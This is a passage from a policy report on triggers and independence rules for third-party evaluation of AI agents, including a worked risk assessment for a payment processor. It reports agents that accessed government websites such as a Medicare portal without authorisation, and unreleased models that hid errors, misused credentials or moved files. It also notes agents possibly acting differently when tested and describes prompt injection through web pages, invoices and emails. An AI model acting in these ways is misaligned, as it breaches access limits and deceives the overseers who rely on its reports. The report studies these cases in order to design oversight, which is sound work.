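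Thorough safety tests are expensive, so Vanschoren proposes that regulators test models in two stages. Every general-purpose model would first get cheap tests of general capability, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model would then get more rigorous tests, for example on weapons or cyberattacks, if it exceeded a capability threshold, showed a warning sign in the cheap tests, or was meant for a high-risk field such as medicine.

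This distinguishes risky models better than compute alone does, but it could miss a model of modest general ability that was unusually good at hacking. Such a model might show no sign of manipulation or loss of control, and unless its developer intended it for a high-risk field, it would probably never reach the cyberattack test. Vanschoren uses this case, among others, to argue for safety benchmarks. Adding a short hacking test and a short biology test to the first stage would narrow this gap.

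The other difficulty is the quality of the benchmarks. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations but notes that many cover only very specific problems and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, but tests for manipulation are at an early stage. In one, an AI tries to persuade another AI to hand over money, which may be a poor measure of how well it would persuade a person.

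If dangerous models are rare, even a fairly accurate benchmark would flag many harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 300 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the rest. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 29 harmless ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged models would be dangerous. That may be acceptable if a flag leads only to closer testing, but a flag would be a poor basis for keeping a model off the market. On AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time, so a strict pass mark could flag much of the market.

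### Users and revenue

A trigger based on the number of users is most useful for harms that increase with the number of conversations. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day gives such advice 1,000 times a day, while one with 10,000 gives it about once every ten days. The number of users is also a large part of the risk from manipulation and from failures that hit many companies at once.

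The number of people who use a model is a poor guide to the risk of attacks, because one criminal group with a capable model could do great damage. A user threshold would miss a capable model with few users and could include a popular program that suggests recipes. It would also miss models that a developer uses only internally. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies on their own computers, and nobody can count those copies reliably.

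Revenue is less directly related to danger, and mainly shows whether a company can afford an evaluation. A revenue threshold would include a rich developer whose models are all harmless, and miss a well-funded laboratory that has not sold anything yet. A threshold for spending on AI would include that laboratory, but not a small team that distils a dangerous model cheaply. Brundage and colleagues explain that legislators use such measures anyway because they are easier to administer and communicate, and because companies can predict when they will apply. Thresholds for companies can also cover everything a company builds, including models it never releases.

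Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could grant quick exemptions. This would help with models that a threshold wrongly includes, but not with those it misses, because their developers have no reason to come forward. A regulator needs the power to bring missed models under the rules on its own initiative, as the European Commission can.

### What is known about deployed agents

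All the triggers discussed so far select models or companies. There is much less data on the agents that companies offer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic source, and documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025.

The researchers started with 95 candidate agents and selected 30. An agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act through tools and handle a variety of tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills, and to meet at least one test of importance, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion. Of the 30, 12 are chat applications with tools, five operate a web browser, and 13 help businesses automate their work.

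For each agent, the researchers recorded 45 kinds of information from public documents, without testing the agents. A second researcher checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments.

The AI Agent Index found documented third-party testing for three agents (Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex) and no information about such testing for 23. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 agents. According to the Index's website, developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

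These figures show a serious lack of disclosure, but some of the 23 agents may have been tested. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they found no public information and use "none" only for confirmed absence. A company may test an agent thoroughly and keep the report private, especially if it describes weaknesses that criminals could use. A disclosure may also reveal little about the testing. HubSpot, which sells business software, says that an outside firm tested its Breeze agents' defences against hackers, but publishes neither the method nor the results.

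The sample also favours well-known products and leaves out agents built for a single field, so the bill-paying agent would not qualify, though a platform for building such agents might. Agents that companies use only internally are excluded as well. The sample is a year old, and this market changes quickly.

Two other findings matter for the choice of trigger. First, nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Testing a few models well would therefore benefit most of the market, as Brundage and colleagues hope, but a flaw in one of them could affect many agents at once. Second, safeguards differ greatly between agents. ChatGPT's agent asks the user before sensitive steps such as paying, while Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, carries on without asking once it has started. Security researchers have found that hostile web pages could make Comet follow their instructions, and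 Staufer and colleagues found no published outside test of it. They warn that regulators and buyers who see only a model's documents may be falsely reassured.

An experiment with a vending machine shows how much the setting can matter. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its offices. The agent lost money at first but did much better after Anthropic improved the models and the supervision. In the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. This is a single case with trivial losses, but training compute can't explain the difference, and results from a test in Anthropic's offices would have been too optimistic.

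A trigger for deployments would avoid this problem, but it would have to be selective. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, note that the bank BNY reports 20,000 employees building agents on its internal platform. If each built one agent and each agent needed a €150,000 evaluation, the total cost would be €3 billion. The bank would then have to repeat the work whenever it changed an agent's model, tools or log-in rights. Hsu and colleagues suggest assessing the platform's common controls once and reusing the result for the agents built on it. This would save money and help an assessor notice a fault that affects every agent on the platform, which separate assessments could easily miss.

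### Which triggers would have caught the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's disclosures offer a rough test of the triggers. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites without permission during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. One of the sites was a Medicare data portal. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. The Australian government learned of the breaches almost three months later. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself did not know about the Medicare breach for months.

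In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, in which unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online during training and evaluation (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In October, it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

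The table shows whether each trigger could have brought in an outside evaluator before the agents reached the portal in the Medicare breach, regardless of what the law required at the time.

| Trigger | Would it have covered the model or company? | Would it have applied in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very probably; Epoch AI puts OpenAI's older GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations | Only if the duty began during training |
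| Capability tests, alone or in a dual trigger | Probably | Only if the tests came before the agents had internet access |
| Number of users | No, if the model had not been released | No |
| Company revenue, with a yearly audit | Yes | Only if the audit happened to come first and covered internal training |
| Release of a model | No, since the breach happened in internal training and evaluation | No |
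| An earlier incident | Yes | Only if OpenAI had noticed an earlier incident quickly |
| Internet access for an agent in training | Yes | Yes |

Most of the triggers would have selected the right company but at the wrong time. The compute and revenue triggers would both have selected OpenAI long before June. The danger arose before any release, when agents that could break into websites were able to reach real ones.

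A trigger based on access would have applied at the right moment. For example, a developer might need an outside review before it gives an agent that can write and run code access to the live internet without a person approving each step. Developers run too many training experiments for an evaluator to review each one, but the evaluator could review the environment they share, including its barriers and alarms, and return when the developer changes them.

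An evaluator may miss the problem even when a model meets the trigger for evaluation. Someone hired to measure hacking ability might correctly report that the model was good at hacking but never check whether it could leave the test environment. For these incidents, a review of OpenAI's barriers and monitoring would probably have been more useful than another benchmark.

The incidents are a biased sample, however, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Its disclosures do not show how many incidents it missed or how often other developers have similar ones. A company that looks harder will also find more. OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems when it disclosed the September incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), so its count could rise even if its agents behaved better. A regulator who used the number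 of disclosed incidents to decide when to require evaluation would penalise honest developers and give the others a reason not to disclose theirs.

### Rare disasters

Even complete incident records would provide little information about the worst outcomes. If 1,000 independent deployments run for a year without a disaster, the upper limit on the yearly risk per deployment is about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, using the common statistical rule of dividing 3 by the number of deployments. If a disaster would cost €100 million, the expected yearly loss per deployment could be anywhere from almost nothing to €300,000. An evaluation costing €150,000 could be well worth its price at the top of that range if it prevented most of the loss, but not at the bottom.

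The calculation is also too optimistic for agents that share a model, because they can all fail together. A year without incidents across 1,000 deployments is hardly better evidence against a hidden flaw in that model than a year without incidents at one deployment.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. The Medicare breach exposed no individual medical records, but it showed that agents in training could get into a government system and that their developer might not notice for months. A duty to report such events promptly would give legislators better data for setting thresholds, especially if it also covered the companies that run agents.

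## A worked assessment: does one agent deployment cross the threshold?

A company that runs agents on a rented model usually has to decide for itself when to bring in an outside evaluator. The EU and American rules on frontier AI apply to developers, and Hsu and colleagues note that the US federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI and agents. The company can still consult voluntary guidance, including three prominent examples published in the first four months of 2026.

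### What the guidance asks of companies that run agents

The most cautious advice comes from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, including CISA and the NSA in the United States. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and the company should check them at every request instead of once at start-up. People should decide which actions need human approval, not the agent.

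One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the bill-paying agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. A criminal takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions and approves payments. The criminal's actions appear in the logs as those of the trusted agent, which delays detection.

Taken literally, this advice rules out agents that move a lot of money, and it gives less guidance to companies that deploy them anyway. The agencies recommend "regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures", meaning systems with powerful permissions, but do not specify how powerful the permissions must be or who counts as a third party. They also warn that current methods for evaluating agents can overlook critical security problems, so a good result from a third-party review would provide limited reassurance.

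Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, is more permissive. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists factors that make harm worse, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to undo, and factors that make it more likely, such as autonomy and exposure to outside systems. The company then limits the risk and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The January version does not call for an outside assessor at any level of risk. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May with advice on multi-agent systems and on people's tendency to trust automation too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

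IMDA's levels of human involvement draw on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper also proposes that a third-party body certify an agent's autonomy. But the certificates would go to the agent's developer, and a customer could change the agent's permissions afterward.

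The third example is the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by Nada Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. It has six levels of autonomy, from L0 (direct human control) to L5 (the user only observes). PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to roles. Companies that buy agents should require suppliers to disclose the level of autonomy and should write safeguards into the contract. The profile also calls for specialist red teams, who test a system by attacking it, but in PPC Land's account it does not require companies to hire them from outside at any level of autonomy.

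Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents, but criticises its controls on three grounds:

- Checkpoints that depend on a count, such as the number of calls to other software, come too late.
- Shutting down one agent does not stop other agents to which it has already passed work.
- Permissions set in advance do not suit agents whose tasks grow as they work.

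The objection to checkpoints is strong for payments. If each payment takes five calls and a person checks after 500 calls, an agent can first make 100 payments of up to €10,000 each, and up to €1 million may be lost. The objection to fixed permissions is weaker, because a payment limit in the bank's own software applies whatever the agent plans. The critique is also somewhat unfair, since PPC Land reports that the profile calls for checks on an agent's plan before it acts and for mandatory human review of high-risk actions. The critic also promotes a rival list of 48 controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, is more favourable to the profile because it looks at both the outcome and how an agent reaches it.

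All this guidance helps a company describe and limit its agents, but it does not specify when the company should pay an outsider to examine them, so the company has to write its own criteria for that.

### A payment processor and its legal role

Suppose a European payment processor runs 4,000 agents on one rented model for 12,000 client companies. The agents read invoices, pay them, and update suppliers' bank details in the clients' accounting systems. They pay out €480 million in an eight-hour working day. Half of that amount is in payments below €10,000, which need no approval. A clerk approves each larger payment. All the figures for this company, including the scores and the cut-off, are illustrative.

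The processor first establishes its legal role. Like the bill-paying company, it is both provider and deployer of its agents. Under the EU's threshold, it would also become the model's provider only if retraining used more than a third of the original training compute. If the model has 400 billion parameters and took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Retraining it on 2 billion tokens of old invoices would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, about 0.01 per cent of the original training compute. The AI Act therefore doesn't trigger an evaluation requirement for the processor, though it should still check what its financial supervisors require.

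### What could go wrong

The processor's staff write down four scenarios:

- A forged invoice fools one agent, which pays a criminal up to €10,000.
- The AI developer updates the model, and all 4,000 agents start to misread the bank details on a common type of invoice.
- A criminal hides an instruction in an invoice. An agent obeys it and replaces a supplier's bank details in a client's accounting system, and other companies' agents copy the false details from there.
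- The processor has to switch off all its agents at once, or the developer withdraws the model, and 12,000 companies cannot pay their suppliers.

The forged invoice is ordinary, insurable fraud, so the staff concentrate on the other three failures. The sudden stop is easy to overlook because switching the agents off is the obvious remedy for the others. If the processor has no other way to pay invoices, the processor's staff may hesitate to switch them off while money is still going out.

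### Scoring the deployment

The staff then score each of eight factors from 0 to 3. The factors overlap with the Code's list of characteristics, but they describe a deployment instead of a model. The table also includes scores for an office drafting assistant built on the same model, with and without permission to send email.

| Factor | What a score of 3 means | Payment agents | Drafting assistant | Assistant that sends email itself |
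|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Serious harm within an hour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spread | Harm passes from one organisation to many others | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the harm | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reach | More than 10,000 outside organisations affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Tool access | Can move money or change other companies' records | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Human oversight | Nobody checks an action beforehand | 2 | 0 | 3 |
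| Shared dependence | Every copy runs on one model, with no substitute | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Other companies' agents | They can set off a payment or a change in records | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total out of 24 | | 22 | 7 | 21 |

A deployment crosses the threshold at a score of 14, but because scores are uncertain, the processor treats 12 or more as crossing it. A high score indicates something close to a systemic risk in the financial sense, though it would not make the deployment a systemic risk under the AI Act.

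Autonomy alone would be too simple a measure of risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents into risk tiers, reasonably calls for stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy. But Hsu and colleagues note that a fully autonomous agent that can only read may be less risky than one that prepares a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. They sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard each action is to undo, and class moving funds as irreversible.

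Human oversight is the hardest factor to score from documents. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that could require human approval. If the processor's smaller payments average €1,200, it handles 200,000 of them a day. At 30 seconds each, approving them all would take about 208 clerks working eight-hour days. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. It also describes a level of oversight at which people approve only payments above a set amount.

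Approval of the larger payments may not work well either. If they average €40,000, there are 6,000 a day, so ten clerks would have 48 seconds for each. Hsu and colleagues would look at how long clerks take, how often they reject or correct a payment, and whether they notice deliberate errors. The processor could add 40 deliberately wrong payments to the queue over a month and block them before any money leaves. If the clerks approve 30 of the 40, their approval is mostly a formality and the score for oversight should rise from 2 to 3.

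### From estimates to a decision

For the three larger scenarios, the staff estimate the yearly probability and the loss to others as ranges.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss to others | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 1–10% | €1.5 million–€120 million | €15,000–€12 million |
| Spreading instruction | 0.5–5% | €5 million–€400 million | €25,000–€20 million |
| Sudden stop | 5–20% | €2 million–€50 million | €100,000–€10 million |
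| Total | | | €140,000–€42 million |

By the processor's own figures, unapproved payments come to €30 million an hour. If a faulty update makes 5 per cent of them go wrong for an hour, the loss is €1.5 million, and if half go wrong for a whole day, it is €120 million. The spreading instruction could cost more because false bank details can sit in clients' records for weeks, and the €10,000 limit does not apply to payments that clients' own systems make. The probabilities are little more than informed guesses, and the highest estimate of the total is 300 times the lowest.

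The processor follows these rules, in this order:

- It does not deploy if the worst plausible loss to others, plus a margin, is more than the company and its insurers could pay.
- Otherwise, it hires an outside evaluator if the score is at least 12, unless even the highest expected loss is too small to justify the fee.
- In all other cases, it tests the deployment internally.

The processor sets the margin by multiplying the worst losses by 1.5, because it expects the value of its payments to rise by up to 50 per cent before the next yearly review. The spreading instruction could then cost €600 million, but the processor and its insurers could pay only €250 million. An evaluator could make this loss less likely but could not cover the €350 million shortfall, so the processor should not deploy the agents as designed.

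The answer would be different if permissions were changed so that new bank details took effect only after a clerk had telephoned the supplier on a number from an earlier contract. The loss from the spreading instruction would fall to between €1 million and €60 million. The largest risk would then be the faulty update, at €180 million including the margin, which the company and its insurers could pay. The score for spread would fall by a point, bringing the total to 21, still far above the line.

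The total expected loss is now between €120,000 and €25 million a year. If an evaluation costs €400,000, including likely delays, and has a 25 per cent chance of preventing the loss, it is worth paying for when the expected loss exceeds €1.6 million. The range includes that figure, so the cost-benefit rule is inconclusive. In that case, the processor's own rules require it to follow the score, so it hires an outside evaluator. This is a sensible default because an unnecessary evaluation wastes €400,000, while a missed flaw could cost other companies more than €100 million.

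The processor can learn from real use before the report is ready. Both IMDA and the cybersecurity agencies recommend gradual deployment. If the processor starts with 100 agents, the faulty update could cost at most about €3 million. The evaluator could examine those agents before the processor adds the other 3,900.

### The drafting assistant

The processor's 3,000 employees also use an assistant that reads internal documents and incoming mail and drafts replies. An employee edits and sends each draft. The assistant scores seven points, three of them because it depends on the same model as the payment agents. A trigger based on training compute or benchmark scores would give the same result for both deployments.

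The worst plausible case is that the assistant includes one client's confidential data in a letter to another client, and the employee sends it without noticing. If that could cost €2 million and has at most a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is no more than €200,000 a year. An evaluator with a 25 per cent chance of preventing it would reduce that loss by at most €50,000, which is less than even a small evaluation would cost, so internal testing is enough. The processor's staff could give the assistant 500 drafting tasks, hide instructions in some of the documents and check the drafts for confidential data.

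One new permission would reverse this result. Suppose the processor lets the assistant send routine replies without an employee reading them, and the payment agents accept instructions from employees' email addresses. A criminal's message could then make an assistant write to the payment agents. If each of the 3,000 employees' assistants ordered two payments of €9,000, the criminal would receive €54 million, and no payment would reach the €10,000 limit. The total score would rise from 7 to 21.

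The payment agents' assessment is also out of date, even though nobody has changed the agents, because they now accept instructions from software that strangers can influence. Hsu and colleagues address this by including in an agent's assessment whatever a second agent may do on its behalf. A company that assesses each agent separately could easily miss the connection. Blocking emailed payment instructions would remove the worst danger, but the assistant could still send false bank details to 12,000 clients.

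### Who decides and what they record

IMDA gives boards and senior executives the task of setting permitted uses and the approach to risk. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and security teams look for weaknesses. But the product team wants to launch the agents it tests. At the processor, the product team should describe the deployment, and two people whose pay doesn't depend on the launch should each score it separately. The board's risk committee should decide whenever either score is 12 or more, or the loss is more than the company could pay. The head of product may object in writing but should not be able to overrule the committee.

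The record first identifies the exact deployment, which for Hsu and colleagues includes the model and its version, the surrounding software, the tools, the log-in rights, the operating environment, the responsible owner and the date. It also marks whether each fact came from a measurement, the live settings, a document or the owner's word, or has no source. This matters when a policy limits an agent to reading client records but its log-in also lets it change them. The processor should add its scenarios, the reasons for each score, the low and high ends of every estimate, the decision and any dissent.

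Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: the company's own description, the company's own tests, and tests by a qualified independent assessor. An assessment as a whole is rated at the level of its weakest part. If an outsider has verified the payment limit but nobody has tested the clerks' approvals, the whole assessment stays at the lowest level. This prevents a company from using an outside test of its easiest feature to claim a higher level for the whole system.

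An assessment should have an expiry date, and some changes should reopen it earlier. Most of these examples apply Hsu and colleagues' list to the processor:

- The agents get a more consequential power, such as opening bank accounts.
- The processor removes an important safeguard, such as the telephone check.
- One agent can pass work to another in a new way.
- A new model version could change behaviour that the tests covered.
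- Payments grow by more than the 50 per cent that the margin allows.

An incident or near miss should also prompt a reassessment, as under the Code. The processor needs software that blocks changes such as a higher payment limit until someone has looked at the assessment, because the engineer making the change may not remember that the assessment exists.

### What the processor cannot find out alone

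The processor can count its own payments and test its own clerks, but it depends on the AI developer to tell it whether an update has changed the model's behaviour, which failures other customers have reported, and how many other payment companies use the same model. If three competitors of the same size use it, withdrawing the model would stop payments for 48,000 companies instead of 12,000. Clients could not simply move to a competitor, and the estimate of €50 million for the sudden stop would be far too low.

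Test results can also be misleading because, as the cybersecurity agencies warn, agents may behave differently during an evaluation. The processor can observe only the model's behaviour, while the developer can also study its internal workings and may be better able to tell whether the model detected the test.

The processor would have to rely mainly on its contract, in which it could ask for notice before each update, the right to keep the old version for a few months, prompt incident reports, and a rough count of other payment companies using the same model. IMDA advises companies to reconsider a deployment if the contract leaves gaps. But a small customer has little bargaining power, and the developer may treat the count as confidential. If information is still missing, the processor should score the unknown factor at 3 and widen its estimates, so that the missing information never makes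 a deployment look safer.

### Honest disagreement and convenient scores

Honest assessors would probably agree about the payment agents. Even if one scored every factor a point lower, the total would be 14, which still calls for an outside evaluator. They would differ more over cases in the middle, such as an agent that groups payments into batches for a clerk to release. One assessor might arrive at 11. Another might add a point for oversight, because no clerk can properly check 500 payments in a batch, and a point for tool access, because releasing the batch is in effect making the payments. A third point, for reading invoices written by suppliers' agents, would bring the total to 14. Only the second assessor's score would call for an outside evaluator.

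The company can cheaply settle the factual part of this disagreement by putting deliberate errors in the batches and seeing how many the clerk notices. The assessors also differ on values, such as how bad a two-day delay in paying wages is, and more testing won't resolve that. The processor should use the higher of the two scores unless the assessors agree on a reason to lower it.

Adding up scores can also understate a severe risk. An agent that deletes old files from a hospital's only backup might score only 10 because it works in one place and deals with no other companies, yet one mistake could destroy records that nobody can restore. The rule on the worst plausible loss therefore has to apply whatever a deployment's score. Hsu and colleagues similarly set minimum results that a good average elsewhere cannot offset.

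A company could avoid independent evaluation, without making a false statement, by splitting one deployment into many. Suppose the processor divides its original 4,000 agents, which can still change bank details, into 40 deployments of 100. The worst loss from each falls from €400 million to €10 million, which the company could pay. The highest expected loss per deployment falls to €1.05 million, so evaluating each one would save about €260,000 and cost €400,000. Assessed separately, none of the 40 deployments would require independent evaluation, although the agents and the danger are the same as before.

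To prevent this, the company should count together all agents that share a model, log-in rights or safeguards. It should also set the cut-off before anyone scores a deployment, since a cut-off chosen afterward tends to land just above the score. Neither rule helps much if the same managers apply it and check it. An outsider could review ten of the year's assessments that fell below the cut-off. At perhaps two days each, this would cost far less than one full evaluation and would probably reveal forty identical deployments that had been assessed separately.

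## Who counts as independent: definitions, field experiments and other industries

The payment processor could choose the consultancy that installed its agents as its outside evaluator. The consultancy already knows the software and could start next week, but it would be testing its own work and might lose the contract to maintain the agents if its report were unfavorable. Few people would call it independent. There would be less agreement about a consultancy that has never worked for the processor but hopes to, and the rules written for AI developers also differ on such cases.

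### Four tests of independence

The Code has the broadest definition. Samwald and colleagues define an "independent external" evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be free from the provider's control when reaching conclusions and making recommendations. Contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies should help to secure this freedom. The second condition matters because a provider that owns no part of an evaluator could still insist on approving its report.

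The main weakness of the definition is that it sets no figure for "dependence". An evaluator that earns 60 per cent of its income from one provider surely depends on it, and one that earns 2 per cent does not. For cases in between, the provider hiring the evaluator makes the first judgment.

The Illinois General Assembly chose a narrower test for its yearly audit. The statute bans financial interests between developer and auditor but expressly allows ordinary fees, so the ban probably covers things like shares. An auditor that earns 90 per cent of its income from one developer could therefore qualify. The statute also sets no waiting period for people who move between the two organisations, and no limit on how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. However, the auditor's report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest they have.

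AEF-1, a standard for evaluators of frontier AI, relies more on disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers, and Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as the first set of standards in the field. They say it includes independence requirements, rules out payment that depends on the results, and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't make the evaluator less dependent.

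Brundage and colleagues' own proposals are the strictest of the four. They want audit firms to avoid relying on any single client for a material share of revenue, and to keep auditing entirely separate from consulting. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they hold. Anyone moving between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction, should first wait out a cooling-off period.

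Other professions often treat fees from one client as material when they reach 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual total. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below those levels, and simple arithmetic supports them. An evaluator with equal fees from every client needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15 per cent, and eleven to keep each below 10 per cent. If the Code covered twelve developers, which is within the range its drafters expected, three specialist evaluators with seven clients each would need 21 contracts between them, or almost two per developer. Evaluators could stay below the limit by also working for banks and hospitals, or the limit could start higher and fall as the market grows.

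Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They would gain if audits became compulsory, although strict independence rules would also bind their employers.

### Five cases

The table applies three of the tests to five possible evaluators. The entries are interpretations, and a regulator could reasonably read some of the wording differently.

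| Evaluator | The Code | Illinois statute | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's internal audit team | No | No | No |
| A consultancy that the company pays | Yes, unless the fee makes it dependent | Yes, if neither has a financial interest in the other and the fee does not vary with the result | Yes, if the company is not a material source of revenue and the consultancy keeps other work separate |
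| A non-profit that takes no fee but needs access | Unclear | Yes | Probably, but continued access could be a source of pressure |
| A government institute | Probably | Unclear | Yes, if it is free from political influence |
| An academic who owns shares in the company | Unclear | No, if the company hires the academic personally; unclear if it hires the university | Not as lead auditor; otherwise yes, with disclosure |

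**An internal team** is clearly not independent, because its members work for the company they are evaluating. Some companies call such teams independent because product managers can't overrule them, and a good internal team may catch a lot of mistakes, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal evaluation enough for credible assurance.

The differences matter most in practice for **consultancies**. Suppose a firm with €40 million in yearly revenue earns €8 million from one AI developer, half of it for the audit and half for fixing the problems the audit finds. Illinois would probably accept the firm. Brundage and colleagues would object both because the developer provides 20 per cent of the firm's revenue and because the firm profits from its own findings. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. The Code could be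 read to either accept or exclude the firm.

**The non-profit** shows that an evaluator can be under pressure without taking any money from developers. If its donors support it because it examines the newest models, losing access to those models could hurt it more than losing a fee. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a paper on evaluation infrastructure, notes, citing earlier research, that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

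Every evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, so counting that need as "operational dependence" under the Code would exclude every evaluator, including the laboratory. It makes more sense to settle access in advance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends clear access rights in the contract, so that a developer is less able to restrict access halfway through a review or block follow-up on a worrying result. It also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes or records can undermine the evaluator's independence.

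A non-profit's donors may also prefer a particular result. A laboratory that raises money by warning about AI might find it awkward to report that a model is harmless. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require evaluators to be neutral about the outcome in both directions, a requirement that neither the Code nor the Illinois statute expressly includes.

**A government institute** usually takes no money from the company, but a minister who wants the company to build a data centre may not welcome a damning report. Brundage and colleagues count government entities among the possible auditors and want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. The Illinois statute leaves some doubt about whether a government body can be the auditor, because it defines a "person" as non-governmental but never defines the "third party" that carries out the audit. If the government also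 buys the model for its own offices, it has a user's interest, which makes it a second party under the ISO/IEC definitions.

**The academic** is the case on which the sources disagree most. Suppose a professor owns €50,000 of shares in the developer. Kalkar and colleagues endorse guidance by Conrad Stosz and colleagues, under which anyone who holds direct equity in the evaluated company, or has an immediate family member who does, should step aside. Brundage and colleagues would let the professor take part in the evaluation but not lead it, because so many experts on frontier AI own such shares that excluding them all might leave too few auditors. The Code's wording fits this case badly, because the professor doesn't depend on the company in any ordinary sense but would lose money if a negative report lowered the share price.

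A workable compromise would bar shareholders from scoring results or writing conclusions, but let them answer narrow technical questions. For example, a biologist with shares could tell the team whether a protocol the model wrote would work in a laboratory, and a colleague without shares could check the answer. Shares held through an ordinary index fund are a smaller problem, and disclosing them is probably enough.

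None of these tests detects friendship or a shared outlook. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by Miranda Bogen and others describing "much cultural or social entanglement" between current evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. Two people who trained together and worry about the same risks may overlook the same things, even if neither owns shares in the company. Hiring evaluators from different fields would help more with this problem than another rule about financial ties.

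### Competence is a separate requirement

Rules need to require both independence and competence, because a retired judge with no shares in any AI company is independent but can't test whether a model can break into a hospital network. An engineer who left the developer last month could run that test very well but isn't independent. The four texts require different kinds of competence.

The Code is the most specific. It asks outside evaluators for significant expertise in the risk and experience in testing models, and lists three indicative qualifications for members of any testing team:

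- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published test for the risk that is also peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is new.

These qualifications suit people who test models, but they are less useful for judging whether someone can assess a company's records and controls, as the Illinois auditor must. Illinois therefore asks for "demonstrated competence" and for audits that follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, but an accounting firm could meet this condition by hiring a few specialists.

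Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. They would allow subcontracting, since few organisations have all this expertise, but one lead auditor would have to be responsible for the whole audit. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could lend credibility to a subcontractor with a conflict of interest. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

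Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators should know the setting where people use the system. A team testing a payment agent, for example, needs someone who has worked in accounts and knows how forged invoices get past clerks. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each approval to one kind of work, so that an evaluator approved to test AI classroom tutors could not automatically test cyber capabilities.

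### The Gujarat experiment

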